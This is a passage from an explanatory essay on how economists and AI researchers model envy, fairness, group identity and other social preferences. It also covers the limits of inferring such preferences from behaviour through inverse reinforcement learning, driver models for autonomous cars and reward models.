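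If Alice and Bob have the same values of C, E and P, their utilities add up to (1 + C)·(w_A + w_B), and the envy and pride terms cancel. Whatever one of them gains from rank, the other loses, so a robot that maximises the sum would act as if neither cared about rank. The terms don't cancel if one cares more about rank than the other. If neither cares about the other's welfare, and E + P is 0.4 for Alice and 0 for Bob, the sum is 1.4·w_A + 0.6·w_B. The robot would then give Alice more than twice the weight of Bob because she cares about rank and he doesn't. Whether a system should count envy and pride is a moral question.

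The model also leaves out a parent who is happy because a child is proud of having beaten everyone else at school. Alice's caring factor multiplies Bob's intrinsic well-being, not his overall utility. This keeps the formula simple because her feelings about him don't depend on his feelings about her. Russell notes considerable dispute about whether a person's own well-being can be neatly separated from concern for others.

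### A dislike of unequal pay

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, two economists, published a formula for inequity aversion in 1999. For one person and one other it is:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The expression max(y − x, 0) is the gap if the other person is ahead and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. α measures how much a person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, Ana's jobs score as follows.

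First job: 90 − 0.25·20 = 85

Second job: 100 − 0.6·30 = 82

Ana again takes the first job, but now her lead counts against it. She takes it because she would mind being 30 behind much more than being 20 ahead.

The third offer from earlier, 90 at a firm where everyone earns 90, has no pay gap, so it scores 90 under both formulas. That is lower than the first job's score if Ana feels envy and pride (98), but higher if she is inequity-averse (85).

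A dislike of being ahead doesn't always lead a person to share. If Ana gives a colleague one unit of pay, she loses one and the gap between them narrows by two. With β = 0.25, the narrower gap is worth only 0.5 to her, so she keeps her money. She would give only if each unit she gave up brought her colleague more than three. If β were above 0.5, she would keep giving until they had equal pay, because each unit she gave would raise her utility by the same amount. The formula predicts that people who divide a sum with a stranger, as in dictator games, keep everything or split it equally. Many people give something in between, so the model needs a curved penalty to describe them.

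Fehr and Schmidt's formula also leaves out how a gap came about. It assigns Ana the same unease at the first firm whether her colleagues were trainees on a normal starting wage or experienced staff whose manager had cheated them. Because the formula contains only amounts, it can't represent a wish for equal respect between people whose pay will always differ.

### Two weights, one for being ahead and one for being behind

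Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, who are also economists, proposed a more general form in 2002. It treats a person's utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − m)·x + m·y

Here m is the weight on the other person's payoff. It equals ρ (rho) when one is ahead and σ (sigma) when one is behind. Both of the earlier formulas are special cases. When Ana is ahead, Fehr and Schmidt's formula becomes x − β·(x − y) = (1 − β)·x + β·y, so ρ = β. When she is behind, the same steps give σ = −α. If C = 0, the formula with envy and pride has the same negative weight, −(E + P), in both positions.

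Written this way, the models differ only in the two numbers. The table shows Ana's scores for the three jobs. Each heading lists her own pay first and her colleagues' pay second.

| Ana's preferences | ρ (ahead) | σ (behind) | 90 and 70 | 100 and 130 | 90 and 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own pay | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Envy and pride | −0.4 | −0.4 | 98 | 88 | 90 |
| Envy without pride | 0 | −0.6 | 90 | 82 | 90 |
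| Inequity aversion | 0.25 | −0.6 | 85 | 82 | 90 |
| Goodwill in both positions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 82 | 103 | 90 |

Envy without pride fits the Californian survey best, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula can express it only if β is zero. The sign of ρ matters most for telling the types apart, so a modeller learns more from watching people who are ahead than people who are behind, because envy and inequity aversion lead to the same behaviour in people who are behind.

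Charness and Rabin also let m fall when the other person has behaved badly. This covers some of what Fehr and Schmidt's formula leaves out, such as when a player refuses a small share from someone who could easily have offered more. It doesn't cover grievances unrelated to the other person's conduct. For example, Ana may resent a colleague's salary although the colleague did nothing except accept it.

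### What to put in for other people's pay

None of these formulas specifies whose pay y stands for. If Ana's reference group is the neighbours who earn 95, and her envy and pride are unchanged, the first job scores 88 and the second 102.

She may well compare herself with both groups. A modeller can represent this by making y a weighted average, with weight s on her colleagues and 1 − s on her neighbours. The first job then scores 88 + 10s and the second 102 − 14s, so she takes the first only if her colleagues make up more than about 58 percent of the comparison. A small error in s can therefore reverse a prediction, even when the model's values for her envy and pride are exactly right.

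The value of y also has to be what Ana believes it to be. If she thinks the second firm pays everyone 100, she will score that job at 100 and accept it, and her utility will drop to 88 when she sees the payroll.

Card and colleagues' data supported rank over gaps. A formula based on rank is U = x + h·R, where R is the share of the reference group that earns less than the person, and h is the value of going from the bottom to the top. Ana's R is 1 at the first job and 0 at the second, so she takes the first if h is more than 10. When the top salary in the office with salaries of 60, 62, 64 and 90 rises to 120, the lowest earner's R stays at 0. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which averages the gaps in groups of more than two, nearly doubles that person's envy, from 7.2 to 13.2 with α = 0.6. But the rank formula implies that Ana would mind earning one dollar less than a colleague just as much as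 earning half the colleague's salary, and it seems unlikely that many people feel that way.

### Letting the weights depend on the group

A person may envy a rival's pay rise and be pleased about a teammate's. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, added this to Charness and Rabin's model by letting both weights change with the other person's group:

m = ρ·(1 + a·G) when ahead

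m = σ·(1 + b·G) when behind

G is 1 if the other person is in the ingroup and 0 if they are in the outgroup. So ρ and σ are the weights for outgroup members, and a and b are the proportions by which those weights change for ingroup members. If a and b are both zero, group membership makes no difference.

To estimate these four numbers, the researchers ran an experiment with up to four stages. In the original version, participants looked at five pairs of paintings, one by Klee and one by Kandinsky in each, and the researchers grouped them by which painter they preferred. Group members then worked on a problem together through an online chat. Next, they divided tokens between two other people, much as the Bristol schoolboys had, without affecting their own earnings. Finally, they played games in pairs in which their own earnings depended on their choices. Participants in a control condition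 played only these games and belonged to no group.

Chen and Li used 24 different games, mostly because one game can't determine a weight precisely. Suppose a player can either keep 10 and leave the other person 2, or keep 8 and leave 5. The second option gives the player 2 less and the other person 3 more, so only a player with a weight above 0.4 should choose it. This choice shows whether the player's weight is above or below 0.4, and games with other payoffs narrow the range. Chen and Li could then estimate the weights that best fit all the choices, which earlier psychological studies with a single game couldn't do.

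| Average weight on the other person's payoff | Outgroup member | Ingroup member |
|---|---|---|
| When the participant is ahead | about 0.32 | about 0.47 |
| When the participant is behind | about −0.11 | about −0.01 |

Chen and Li report these differences as a 47 percent increase in charity and a 93 percent decrease in envy, so a is 0.47 and b is −0.93. A typical participant who was ahead would give up one dollar if an outgroup member gained at least 2.1 dollars, or if an ingroup member gained about 1.1. A typical participant who was behind would give up a dollar to harm an outgroup member only if it cost that person about ten. Envy toward outgroup members was therefore already weak, and the 93 percent decrease means it nearly disappeared toward ingroup members.

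Participants were also 19 percent more likely to reward good behaviour and 13 percent less likely to punish bad behaviour when the other person belonged to their own group. They chose the option with the highest total payoff more often with ingroup members, so pairs from the same group earned more.

The estimates don't carry over to salaries. If Ana had the average weights towards outgroup members, the first job would score about 84 and the second about 97, so she would take the second. With the ingroup weights, she would prefer it by a wider margin. The participants compared small experimental payments with an anonymous partner's, and they usually wanted to help when they were ahead. Someone who sees colleagues every day for years, and whose employer treats pay as a measure of merit, may react differently. A modeller can borrow the form of the equation but should re-estimate the weights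 for each kind of decision.

One pair of values for a and b won't fit everybody either. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, argue that individual propensities may be a key explanation for group bias. If they are right, each person needs their own pair, and both values would be zero for a non-groupy person.

The estimates of a and b may also include the expected return that Yamagishi proposed as the source of favouritism. Chen and Li describe an experiment by Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari in which players cooperated more with their own group when both players moved at the same time. The difference disappeared when players believed that they were moving first and that their partner could then repay them directly. In a utility function, such expectations belong in the probabilities, not the weights.

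In one version of the experiment, some participants played the paired games only with ingroup members, and the rest played only with outgroup members. Since no participant played with both groups, they had less reason to guess that the experimenter wanted to see them treat the groups differently.

Chen and Li's model lacks any term for how the group as a whole is doing. It adjusts Ana's feelings towards the person in front of her, but the retired nurse who votes for better pay for nurses is thinking of a profession. A formula that covers both a group's welfare and its lead over another group would be:

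U = x + g·I + d·(I − O)

I and O are the average payoffs of the ingroup and the outgroup, g is the weight on the ingroup's welfare, and d is the weight on its lead over the outgroup. A Bristol boy with these preferences would choose one end of the table or the other, depending on whether d or g is greater. A boy who settles on 13 points for each must also care about fairness or something else the formula omits.

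### Rules for a kind of person

In all these models, people care about what somebody receives. The trade unionist who won't cross a picket line cares about what she herself does. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, brought such preferences into economics with a utility function that has a separate place for identity:

U = U(own actions, others' actions, I)

In the utility function, I stands for a person's identity, or self-image. It depends on the social categories to which people assign the person, how well the person matches each category's ideal, and the category's prescriptions, which are the rules for how its members should behave. Following the prescriptions supports a person's self-image, and breaking them causes discomfort. For example, if people regard a job as unsuitable for a woman, a woman who takes it may suffer anxiety, which changes what the job is worth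 to her even if the work and pay are the same as a man's. Men whose own self-image depends on the same rule may also suffer anxiety when she takes the job.

Akerlof and Kranton also built a small game in which one person's breach affects another. A picket-line version, with invented numbers, might work like this. A day's work during the strike pays 100, and a unionist who crosses the line loses 60 to discomfort. If nobody could respond, she would gain 40 and go in. A fellow member who sees her cross loses 30, because her act undermines what it means to be a member. He can undo that loss by shunning her, and he would, since he loses only 20 by doing so. She loses another 50 when he shuns her. Crossing would then leave her at 100 − 60 − 50 = −10, so she stays outside.

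Nobody in this example crosses or gets shunned, so a record of behaviour would not show the threat. A modeller who left out identity would have to conclude that she doesn't want the 100. Adding only her private discomfort would not explain her choice either, since a discomfort of 60 isn't enough to keep her out. To predict what she does, the modeller needs to know the rule and what other members would do if she broke it.

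Identity can also lead Ana to the same decision. Suppose the second firm is a tobacco company, and she thinks of herself as someone who doesn't work for one. Subtracting 15 for that conflict lowers the second job's score to 85, so she would prefer the first job, at 90, even if she didn't consider her colleagues' pay.

Akerlof and Kranton's model can explain almost any behaviour after the event, because a modeller can always add a prescription to fit it. The model is testable only with independent evidence of what the prescriptions are and who feels bound by them. It also doesn't explain where prescriptions come from or why they change. Chen and Li present their measurements partly as a step towards a model that generates the norm instead of assuming it.

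*Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012), a post on the blog Understanding Society, raises a philosophical objection. It agrees that identities and commitments are part of ordinary decision-making and that economists can't dismiss them as irrational, but it rejects adding identity "utilities" to a larger utility function. If the discomfort of crossing a picket line lowers the unionist's utility by 60, some wage must be high enough to make her cross. She may say that no wage would be enough, and that she never weighed the wage against anything because crossing was not among her options. A modeller can reproduce her behaviour by giving crossing an enormous disutility or by removing it from her options. Either method will predict what she does as long as she means what she says. But the first treats her principle as a very strong aversion, which would be a poor description if she feels no discomfort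 and simply thinks crossing would be wrong.

### Choosing which group to identify with

Akerlof and Kranton's basic model takes a person's categories as given. But most people belong to several groups and don't care about all of them equally. In 2009 the economist Moses Shayo published a model in which people choose the group they identify with. In a simplified notation, a person who identifies with group J has the utility:

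U = x + v·S_J − t·(d_J)²

S_J is the group's status, which depends on how it compares with other groups. The distance d_J is how different the person feels from a typical member. The numbers v and t measure how much the person cares about status and distance, and x is material payoff, as before. People identify with whichever group gives them the highest total utility. They want to belong to a group that others look up to, but they are uncomfortable identifying with people who are very different from them.

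Suppose the retired nurse can identify with nurses or with her nation, and that v and t are both 1. Nurses have a status of 4 and she is at a distance of 1 from them, so identifying with them adds 4 − 1 = 3. The nation has a status of 10 and a distance of 2, so identifying with it adds 10 − 4 = 6, and she identifies with the nation. If the status of nurses rises to 8, identifying with them adds 7, and she identifies with them instead.

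Her choice of group changes what she wants. While she identifies with the nation, her utility includes its standing but not that of nurses, so she may care more about a medal table than about a pay settlement for her old profession. Shayo used the model to study class and nation. A poor worker may identify with the nation because it has more status than the poor, and then support less redistribution than a worker on the same income who identifies with a class. Policies can in turn affect status. If workers who identify with their class win higher wages, the class gains status and identifying with it becomes more attractive. The same society can therefore have more than one stable combination of identities and policies.

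In Shayo's model, a person's distance from a group also depends on salience, meaning which attributes the person is paying attention to. An international football match draws attention to nationality, which makes compatriots seem more similar and the nation closer. The nurse's score for the nation would rise for the evening, even though she values status as much as before.

This accounts for something that Chen and Li's model can't, because their G is fixed by the experimenter. But in the basic version, each person identifies with one group at a time, whereas a nurse may care about both nurses and the nation in the same vote. It also assumes that a group is open to anyone who wants to identify with it. An immigrant may feel close to a new country and admire it, yet have neighbours who refuse to treat them as a member. Other people's decisions about membership then matter as much as the immigrant's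 own choice, and Akerlof and Kranton's assigned categories describe the situation better.

### Combining identity preferences without adding them up

A model that includes several of a person's preferences has to combine them, usually with a weighted sum, in which a large gain on one preference can make up for a loss on another. This works well enough for pay and holidays, but less obviously for the preferences that make up a person's idea of who they are.

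Alignment research contains a proposal to keep identity preferences apart from preferences about the world for this reason. Someone may wish to understand a piece of mathematics, which is different from wishing that somebody understood it, and a machine that solved the problem and published the proof would satisfy only the second wish. Identity preferences also seem more fragile, in that a system can easily lose one of them while improving everything else. The proposal is to combine them by a soft minimum instead of a sum. One common formula for n preferences, satisfied to the degrees v₁ to vₙ, is:

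softmin = −(1/k)·ln[(e^(−k·v₁) + … + e^(−k·vₙ))/n]

When k is close to zero, the result is close to the ordinary average of the values. When k is large, the result is close to the lowest value, so it depends almost entirely on the preference that is doing worst.

Suppose Ana wants to be a loyal friend and an honest accountant, and that a model scores each from 0 to 10. Her friend asks her to overlook an irregularity in his accounts. If she agrees, she scores 10 for loyalty and 1 for honesty. If she refuses but helps him correct the accounts, she scores 5 for each. A sum favours agreeing, by 11 to 10. The soft minimum with k = 1 favours refusing, by 5 to about 1.7. A system that used the sum would help Ana become an excellent friend but a dishonest accountant, and she might not see herself as that person.

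The soft minimum also has drawbacks. It compares the levels of preferences directly, so they must all be on a common scale, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a 5 for loyalty equals a 5 for honesty. It can also give too much influence to an aspiration that a person hardly cares about. If Ana vaguely thinks of herself as a pianist but never practises, that preference will score close to zero, and a strict version of the rule will prioritize piano practice regardless of what else is happening in her life. Weighting the preferences could reduce this problem, but someone would have to choose the weights.

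Under the same proposal, how a model combines a person's preferences should ultimately depend on the trade-offs that person would accept. If Ana would accept a little dishonesty for a great deal of loyalty, a sum with the right weights describes her correctly and the soft minimum doesn't. If no amount of loyalty would make her accept it, even the soft minimum allows too much compensation, because for any finite k a higher loyalty score still makes up for some loss of honesty when the two scores are close.

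## Can a system recover these concerns from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a computer searches for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse method starts with the behaviour, such as a record of Ana's job choices, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. It also needs an assumption about how well she chooses. The simplest is that she always takes the option with the highest reward. A more common one is that she is noisily rational, meaning that she sometimes makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. Either assumption lets the software discard reward functions that fit her choices badly, but those that remain may differ greatly in what they imply she wants.

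### Envy that looks like malice

The linear model gives Ana a utility of (1 + E + P)·x + (C − E − P)·y, where x is her own pay and y her colleagues'. With E = P = 0.2 and C = 0, as before, this comes to:

U = 1.4x − 0.4y

Mara, another applicant, feels neither envy nor pride, but she wishes her colleagues ill. Her C is −2/7, so her utility is:

U = x − (2/7)·y

Multiplying Mara's formula by 1.4 gives Ana's.

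| Own pay and colleagues' pay | Ana (envy and pride) | Mara (malice) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 70 | 98 | 70.0 |
| 90 and 90 | 90 | 64.3 |
| 100 and 130 | 88 | 62.9 |

The two women rank every possible pair of salaries in the same order, so more choices of this kind would not help a system tell them apart. Lena ranks the salaries the same way too. She likes her colleagues and has a C of 0.3, but she is also very competitive, with E and P both at 0.41. Her utility is 1.82x − 0.52y, which is Mara's multiplied by 1.82, so a system that knows only Lena's job choices can't tell that she wishes anyone well.

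The system can't recover these concerns from how often people choose by mistake, because it doesn't know how careful each person is. Ana's first job beats her second by 10 points and Mara's by only 7.1, so if they were equally careful, Mara would pick the second job by mistake more often. In the usual formula for noisy choice, the odds of choosing an option grow exponentially with its lead in utility. With a sensitivity of 0.1 per point, Ana would take the first job 73 percent of the time and Mara 67 percent. But if Mara were more careful, with a sensitivity of 0.14, she would also take the first job 73 percent of the time.

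None of this matters for predicting which job each woman takes, but it does matter when a system's actions change whom the women compare themselves with, or when the system has to decide whose wishes deserve support.

### What would tell them apart

Suppose each woman moves to a new firm and begins comparing herself with her new colleagues instead of her old ones. Before the move, all three would have paid up to about 2.9 to cut their colleagues' pay by 10. Afterwards, Ana would pay nothing to harm her former colleagues, because their pay no longer affects her standing. Mara would still pay up to about 2.9, while Lena would pay up to about 1.6 to spare them the loss. The test works only if the women have stopped comparing themselves with their former colleagues, and Ana may continue to do so for years.

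A researcher could also hide the outcome. If Ana's envy is a feeling that comes from seeing a gap, she has little reason to pay for a cut in someone's salary when she will never learn whether it happened. Mara still has the same reason to pay. However, some people want to actually be ahead, not just believe they are. They would choose as Mara does, and the test would wrongly class them as malicious.

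A third kind of evidence is a sudden change in behaviour at the point of equality, which economists call a kink. Someone with an envy term of 0.4 and no pride would pay 2.9 to lower colleagues' pay by 10 while well behind them, and nothing once ahead. Simple malice produces no kink, because it gives other people's pay the same weight in both positions. The kink's location can also show whom someone compares themselves with. If Ana's behaviour changes when her pay passes 95, she is probably comparing herself with her neighbours. But the test would fail on Ana as described above, because equal envy and pride also produce no kink. It should work better on the Californian employees, who minded being behind much more than they enjoyed being ahead.

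A system can also ask people for their reasons. Few will admit to envy, and fewer to malice, so their answers are weak evidence on their own. Asking is more useful for learning whom a person compares herself with, because that is less embarrassing to reveal and choices between jobs rarely show it directly.

### Wanted for itself or for show

A customer who pays extra for a platinum card may enjoy having it, or may want other people to see it. Economists call the second motive signalling, which means spending money to show others something they can't easily observe, such as wealth, taste or loyalty to a group. Both motives lead to the same purchase, but they can lead to different behaviour later. If Ana buys a fine watch because she likes owning one, she will still want it when she works from home, but she may not if she buys it for clients to see.

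Comparing public and private choices can separate the value of being seen with something from the value of having it. Suppose Ana would pay 100 for a plain watch, 140 for a fine one that nobody else could ever know about, and 200 for a fine one she can wear to work. Then being seen with the fine watch is worth 60 to her. The extra 40 she would pay for it in private may reflect its high rank among watches or simply its workmanship. The 60 is also a mixture, since she may want her clients' respect or only their business. And if she worries about looking vain, she will pay less for the watch she can wear to work, so the difference will understate how much she wants to be noticed.

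The Indonesian bank's experiment separated demand for the platinum card from demand for its benefits, but it did not offer a card whose platinum label only the owner could see. Buyers would seem to want the rank for itself if such a card sold as well as the visible one, and to want others to see it if it sold no better than the plain card. The experiment across 42 nations did compare public and private choices for group loyalty, and people still favoured their own group in private.

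Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. In *How Do We Choose Our Identity?*, Atkin, Colson-Sihra and Shayo (2019) used what Indian households eat to infer whether they identify more with their religion or with their ethnic group. A family may avoid a forbidden food out of sincere identification, or only because relatives and employers expect it. The inferred shifts in identity also coincided with shifts in votes for religious and ethnic parties, which neighbours can observe less easily than meals. Atkin and colleagues take this as some support for sincerity, though they accept that they can't clearly separate psychological benefits from material ones such as jobs and business contacts.

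They add that the distinction affects only their estimates of welfare. An economist forecasting food sales therefore does not need to resolve it, but an assistant that advises people on what to buy makes a judgement about welfare each time. If Ana wants the watch only to win clients, a good reference from a former client might serve her better.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All of these tests infer a motive from a change in someone's choices, and they take for granted that the person chooses sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. Observers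 see only the behaviour that results, and for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects the two. Ana's acceptance of the first job fits all of these accounts:

| What Ana wants | How she turns wants into choices |
|---|---|
| Good pay and a high rank | She picks the best option |
| Only the highest pay | She wrongly lets her colleagues' pay distract her |
| Low pay and a low rank | She always picks the worst option for herself |
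| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed habit |

If the planner is specified in enough detail, each account can match everything else Ana does. The problem remains even when, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer knows exactly how a person would act in every situation. More observation therefore can't solve it, whereas a change of reference group could clear up the confusion between Ana and Mara. If a system picks one of the reward functions that fit and maximises it, the system can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst one possible.

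Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations doesn't help rule out the last two accounts, even though they look contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any account of Ana has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The fixed-habit account is barely longer than that description, since it consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero. A believable account needs much more detail, including the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify such differences.

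Even if a system found the believable account of a person's behaviour, favouring simpler accounts could not rule out the exact opposite one. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs and leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, a woman who wants to rank high and chooses well acts just like one who wants to rank low and chooses as badly as possible.

Parts of the argument are not proven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that believable accounts are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. They also acknowledge that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. They explain that people share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, and that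 these don't come from observation alone. A system that infers preferences needs some of these assumptions too.

For many preferences the assumptions are uncontroversial. Nearly everyone would say that a diner who misread the menu and ordered liver made a mistake. People agree much less about rank. One economist may see Ana's sacrifice of 10 as a bias to correct, while another sees it as a reasonable trade for being ahead. No record of Ana's choices can settle that disagreement, because both economists predict the same choices. The system's builders therefore have to decide what would count as a mistake about rank. For example, they might treat a choice as mistaken if Ana regrets it after seeing how it turned out.

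Some evidence about motives comes from how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens could beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. These goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could follow her reasoning could tell them apart by seeing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But they would need to know which of her thoughts represents which fact, and that is hard to work out for a human brain.

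### Identity in the shopping basket

Researchers can still learn a good deal if they assume more. Atkin and colleagues assumed that people who identify with a group try to eat as the group does. A Hindu from Gujarat can't easily become a Muslim or a Tamil, but can identify mainly as a Hindu or mainly as a Gujarati, and the two identities come with different diets. Shayo's earlier model already included status and salience, and the new model adds the cost of following a group's rules.

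The data came from about 350,000 household surveys between 1987 and 2000, covering 124 foods. Scripture and anthropologists' accounts had recorded some of the rules long before anyone looked at the purchases. Hindus avoid beef, Muslims avoid pork and alcohol, and upper-caste Hindus also avoid alcohol and meat in general. These rules supply the independent evidence that Akerlof and Kranton's model needs.

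To study salience, Atkin and colleagues used newspaper reports of 505 riots between Hindus and Muslims. They compared households of the same religion and ethnicity in places with and without violence, accounting for prices and incomes. Around the time of a riot, Hindus were more likely to avoid beef and Muslims to avoid pork. In the raw data, lower-caste Hindus began giving up beef before the violence reached the newspapers. Atkin and colleagues suggest that rising tension had already made religion salient, but they can't fully rule out that hardening identities helped cause the riots.

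More surprisingly, when pork became more expensive, Muslim households also bought less alcohol. This is hard to explain with an ordinary model of demand, because people don't need pork to enjoy alcohol. In the identity model, a Muslim who sometimes eats pork gives up less by following his religion's rules when pork is expensive. If he then starts to identify as a Muslim, he gives up alcohol as well. A model that treated his tastes for pork and alcohol as separate would miss this connection.

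Over the whole period, cost and status changed identities more than conflict did, mainly because riots were rare and their effect faded after about nine months. Atkin and colleagues wrote in their first draft that costs appeared to play "a dominant role", but later softened this to "an important role".

These findings describe populations, and a system would find it harder to infer one household's concerns. Suppose half the members of a religion identify with it strongly and never eat a forbidden food, and 80 percent of the others also avoid it. Seeing a family avoid the food raises the probability of strong identification only from 50 to about 56 percent, because the family may dislike the taste or be unable to afford it. Seeing the family buy the food would lower the probability to zero. So when most people follow a rule, a system learns far more from a purchase that breaks it than from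 one that follows it.

### Finding groups from patterns of agreement

The Indian study started with a list of religions and regions, but many groups, such as a faction in an office, have no name that a survey would record. The psychologists Lau, Pouncy, Gershman and Cikara have modelled how people detect such groups from who agrees with whom. In their model, summarised in *Social-Structure Learning*, an observer starts with beliefs about how people might divide into groups and updates them as evidence comes in. The calculation below simplifies this model and uses invented numbers.

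Ana knows how she, Ben and Cara would vote on six office questions. Cara's votes differ between two versions of the story:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cara, first version | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cara, second version | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

If each group is equally likely to lean yes or no on each question, and each member votes with the group 90 percent of the time, two members of the same group agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50 percent for people in separate groups. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that two people share a group by 0.82/0.5 = 1.64, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. For three people, the odds that they all share one group, rather than belong to three separate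 groups, are multiplied by 2.92 when all agree and by 0.36 when one dissents.

Ana and Ben agree four times and disagree twice, which gives 1.64⁴ × 0.36² = 0.94. This is close to 1, so their own votes give almost no evidence about whether they belong together. Cara's votes give more. Three people can be grouped in five ways, and the table shows how strongly the votes support each one compared with putting each person in a separate group.

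| Grouping | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| Ana and Ben, with Cara apart | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ana and Cara, with Ben apart | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Cara, with Ana apart | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| All separate | 1 | 1 |

If all five groupings were equally likely at the start, the probability that Ana and Ben share a group is the sum of the first two rows divided by the total. It is 52 percent in the first version and 28 percent in the second, although Ana and Ben voted the same way in both. The probability differs because Cara links them in the first version, while in the second she and Ben look like a group without Ana.

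People seem to reason in a similar way. In the task used in *Social structure learning in human anterior insula*, participants gave their opinions on eight political issues and learned those of three strangers, A, B and C. They then chose to side with A or B on an unknown issue. The model predicts that participants will see B as less of an ally when C's opinions put B and C in a group that excludes the participant. According to *Social-Structure Learning*, experiments with adults and children support the model and rule out the possibility that people only count how often they agree with each person.

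A system could use this method to propose an ingroup for Ana without asking her, but she may not care about the group it finds. She may vote with Ben and Cara on office questions and feel no loyalty to them. The retired nurse may disagree with most nurses about politics and still care how nurses fare. The calculation can suggest which groups exist, but the system needs other evidence, such as what Ana gives up for a group's sake, to tell whether she identifies with any of them.

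### How selfish is the driver in the next lane?

Self-driving cars have to guess how much other drivers care about anyone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, did this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the balance between oneself and another person as an angle φ:

U = cos(φ)·(own reward) + sin(φ)·(other's reward)

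At 0 degrees a driver is egoistic and ignores the other driver's reward. At 45 degrees the driver weighs both rewards equally, and at 90 degrees counts only the other driver's. At −45 degrees the driver is competitive and maximises their own reward minus the other driver's.

The researchers first applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of a Los Angeles highway to learn what drivers want for themselves. To estimate a driver's angle, they calculated the path the car would take at each of many angles, and treated an angle as more likely the more closely its path matched the one the car actually took. Because drivers respond to each other, the researchers solved for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither driver could do better by changing course alone.

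The method was tested on 92 merges. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lane. Compared with this baseline, modelling all drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced the prediction error by 5 percent. Using the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18 percent, and updating the angle from moment to moment reduced it by 25 percent.

Updating the angle is useful for the car, but the changes make it harder to interpret as a preference. The angle seems to measure the situation as well as the person. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when he dropped back to make room, and egoistic again after the other car had moved in. His character can hardly have changed twice in a few seconds. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them, but a driver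 whose lane is about to end has to push in, however considerate he is elsewhere.

A system can estimate the angle only while the drivers affect each other. In a simulation with a driver whose true angle was 80 degrees, the estimate was poor before the merge, settled close to the true value during it, and drifted away afterwards. A driver alone on the road shows nothing about how he treats others, just as Ana's choices between firms with identical salaries for colleagues would show nothing about her concern for rank.

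The angle also fails to distinguish envy from malice. Ana, Mara and Lena all have an angle of about −16 degrees, because its tangent is −2/7 for each of them. This doesn't affect a self-driving car, which only has to predict whether the next driver will make room, but it soon matters for a career adviser. Ana's colleagues will change, and her angle towards the old ones will change with them.

Later work has tried to separate a driver's goals from their attitude to others. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver personal weights on three driving objectives as well as a social value orientation, so two drivers with the same goals can respond differently to a car joining the highway. The model still assumes that a driver who doesn't know what others intend is equally cooperative, or equally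 competitive, on all three objectives. It would not fit someone who gladly slows down to let others in but refuses to leave them much space. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) calculates how the outcome of a two-player game shifts as each player gives more weight to the other, and treats that weight as something designers can adjust to improve the joint result.

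## What do today's reward models and personalisation methods capture?

While a self-driving car estimates how much one driver cares about another, a chatbot's reward model learns from the combined choices of hundreds or thousands of people. It usually gives each answer a single score for all of them, which can hide how the answer affects a particular group.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers call the people who compare answers for a reward model annotators. Each record contains a question, two answers and the annotator's choice. Most developers turn these records into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b:

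P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share s of annotators prefers a, the best fit makes the formula's probability equal to s, which puts a ahead by ln(s/(1 − s)). In practice, a neural network calculates the score from the text of the question and the answer, so it can score answers that nobody has compared.

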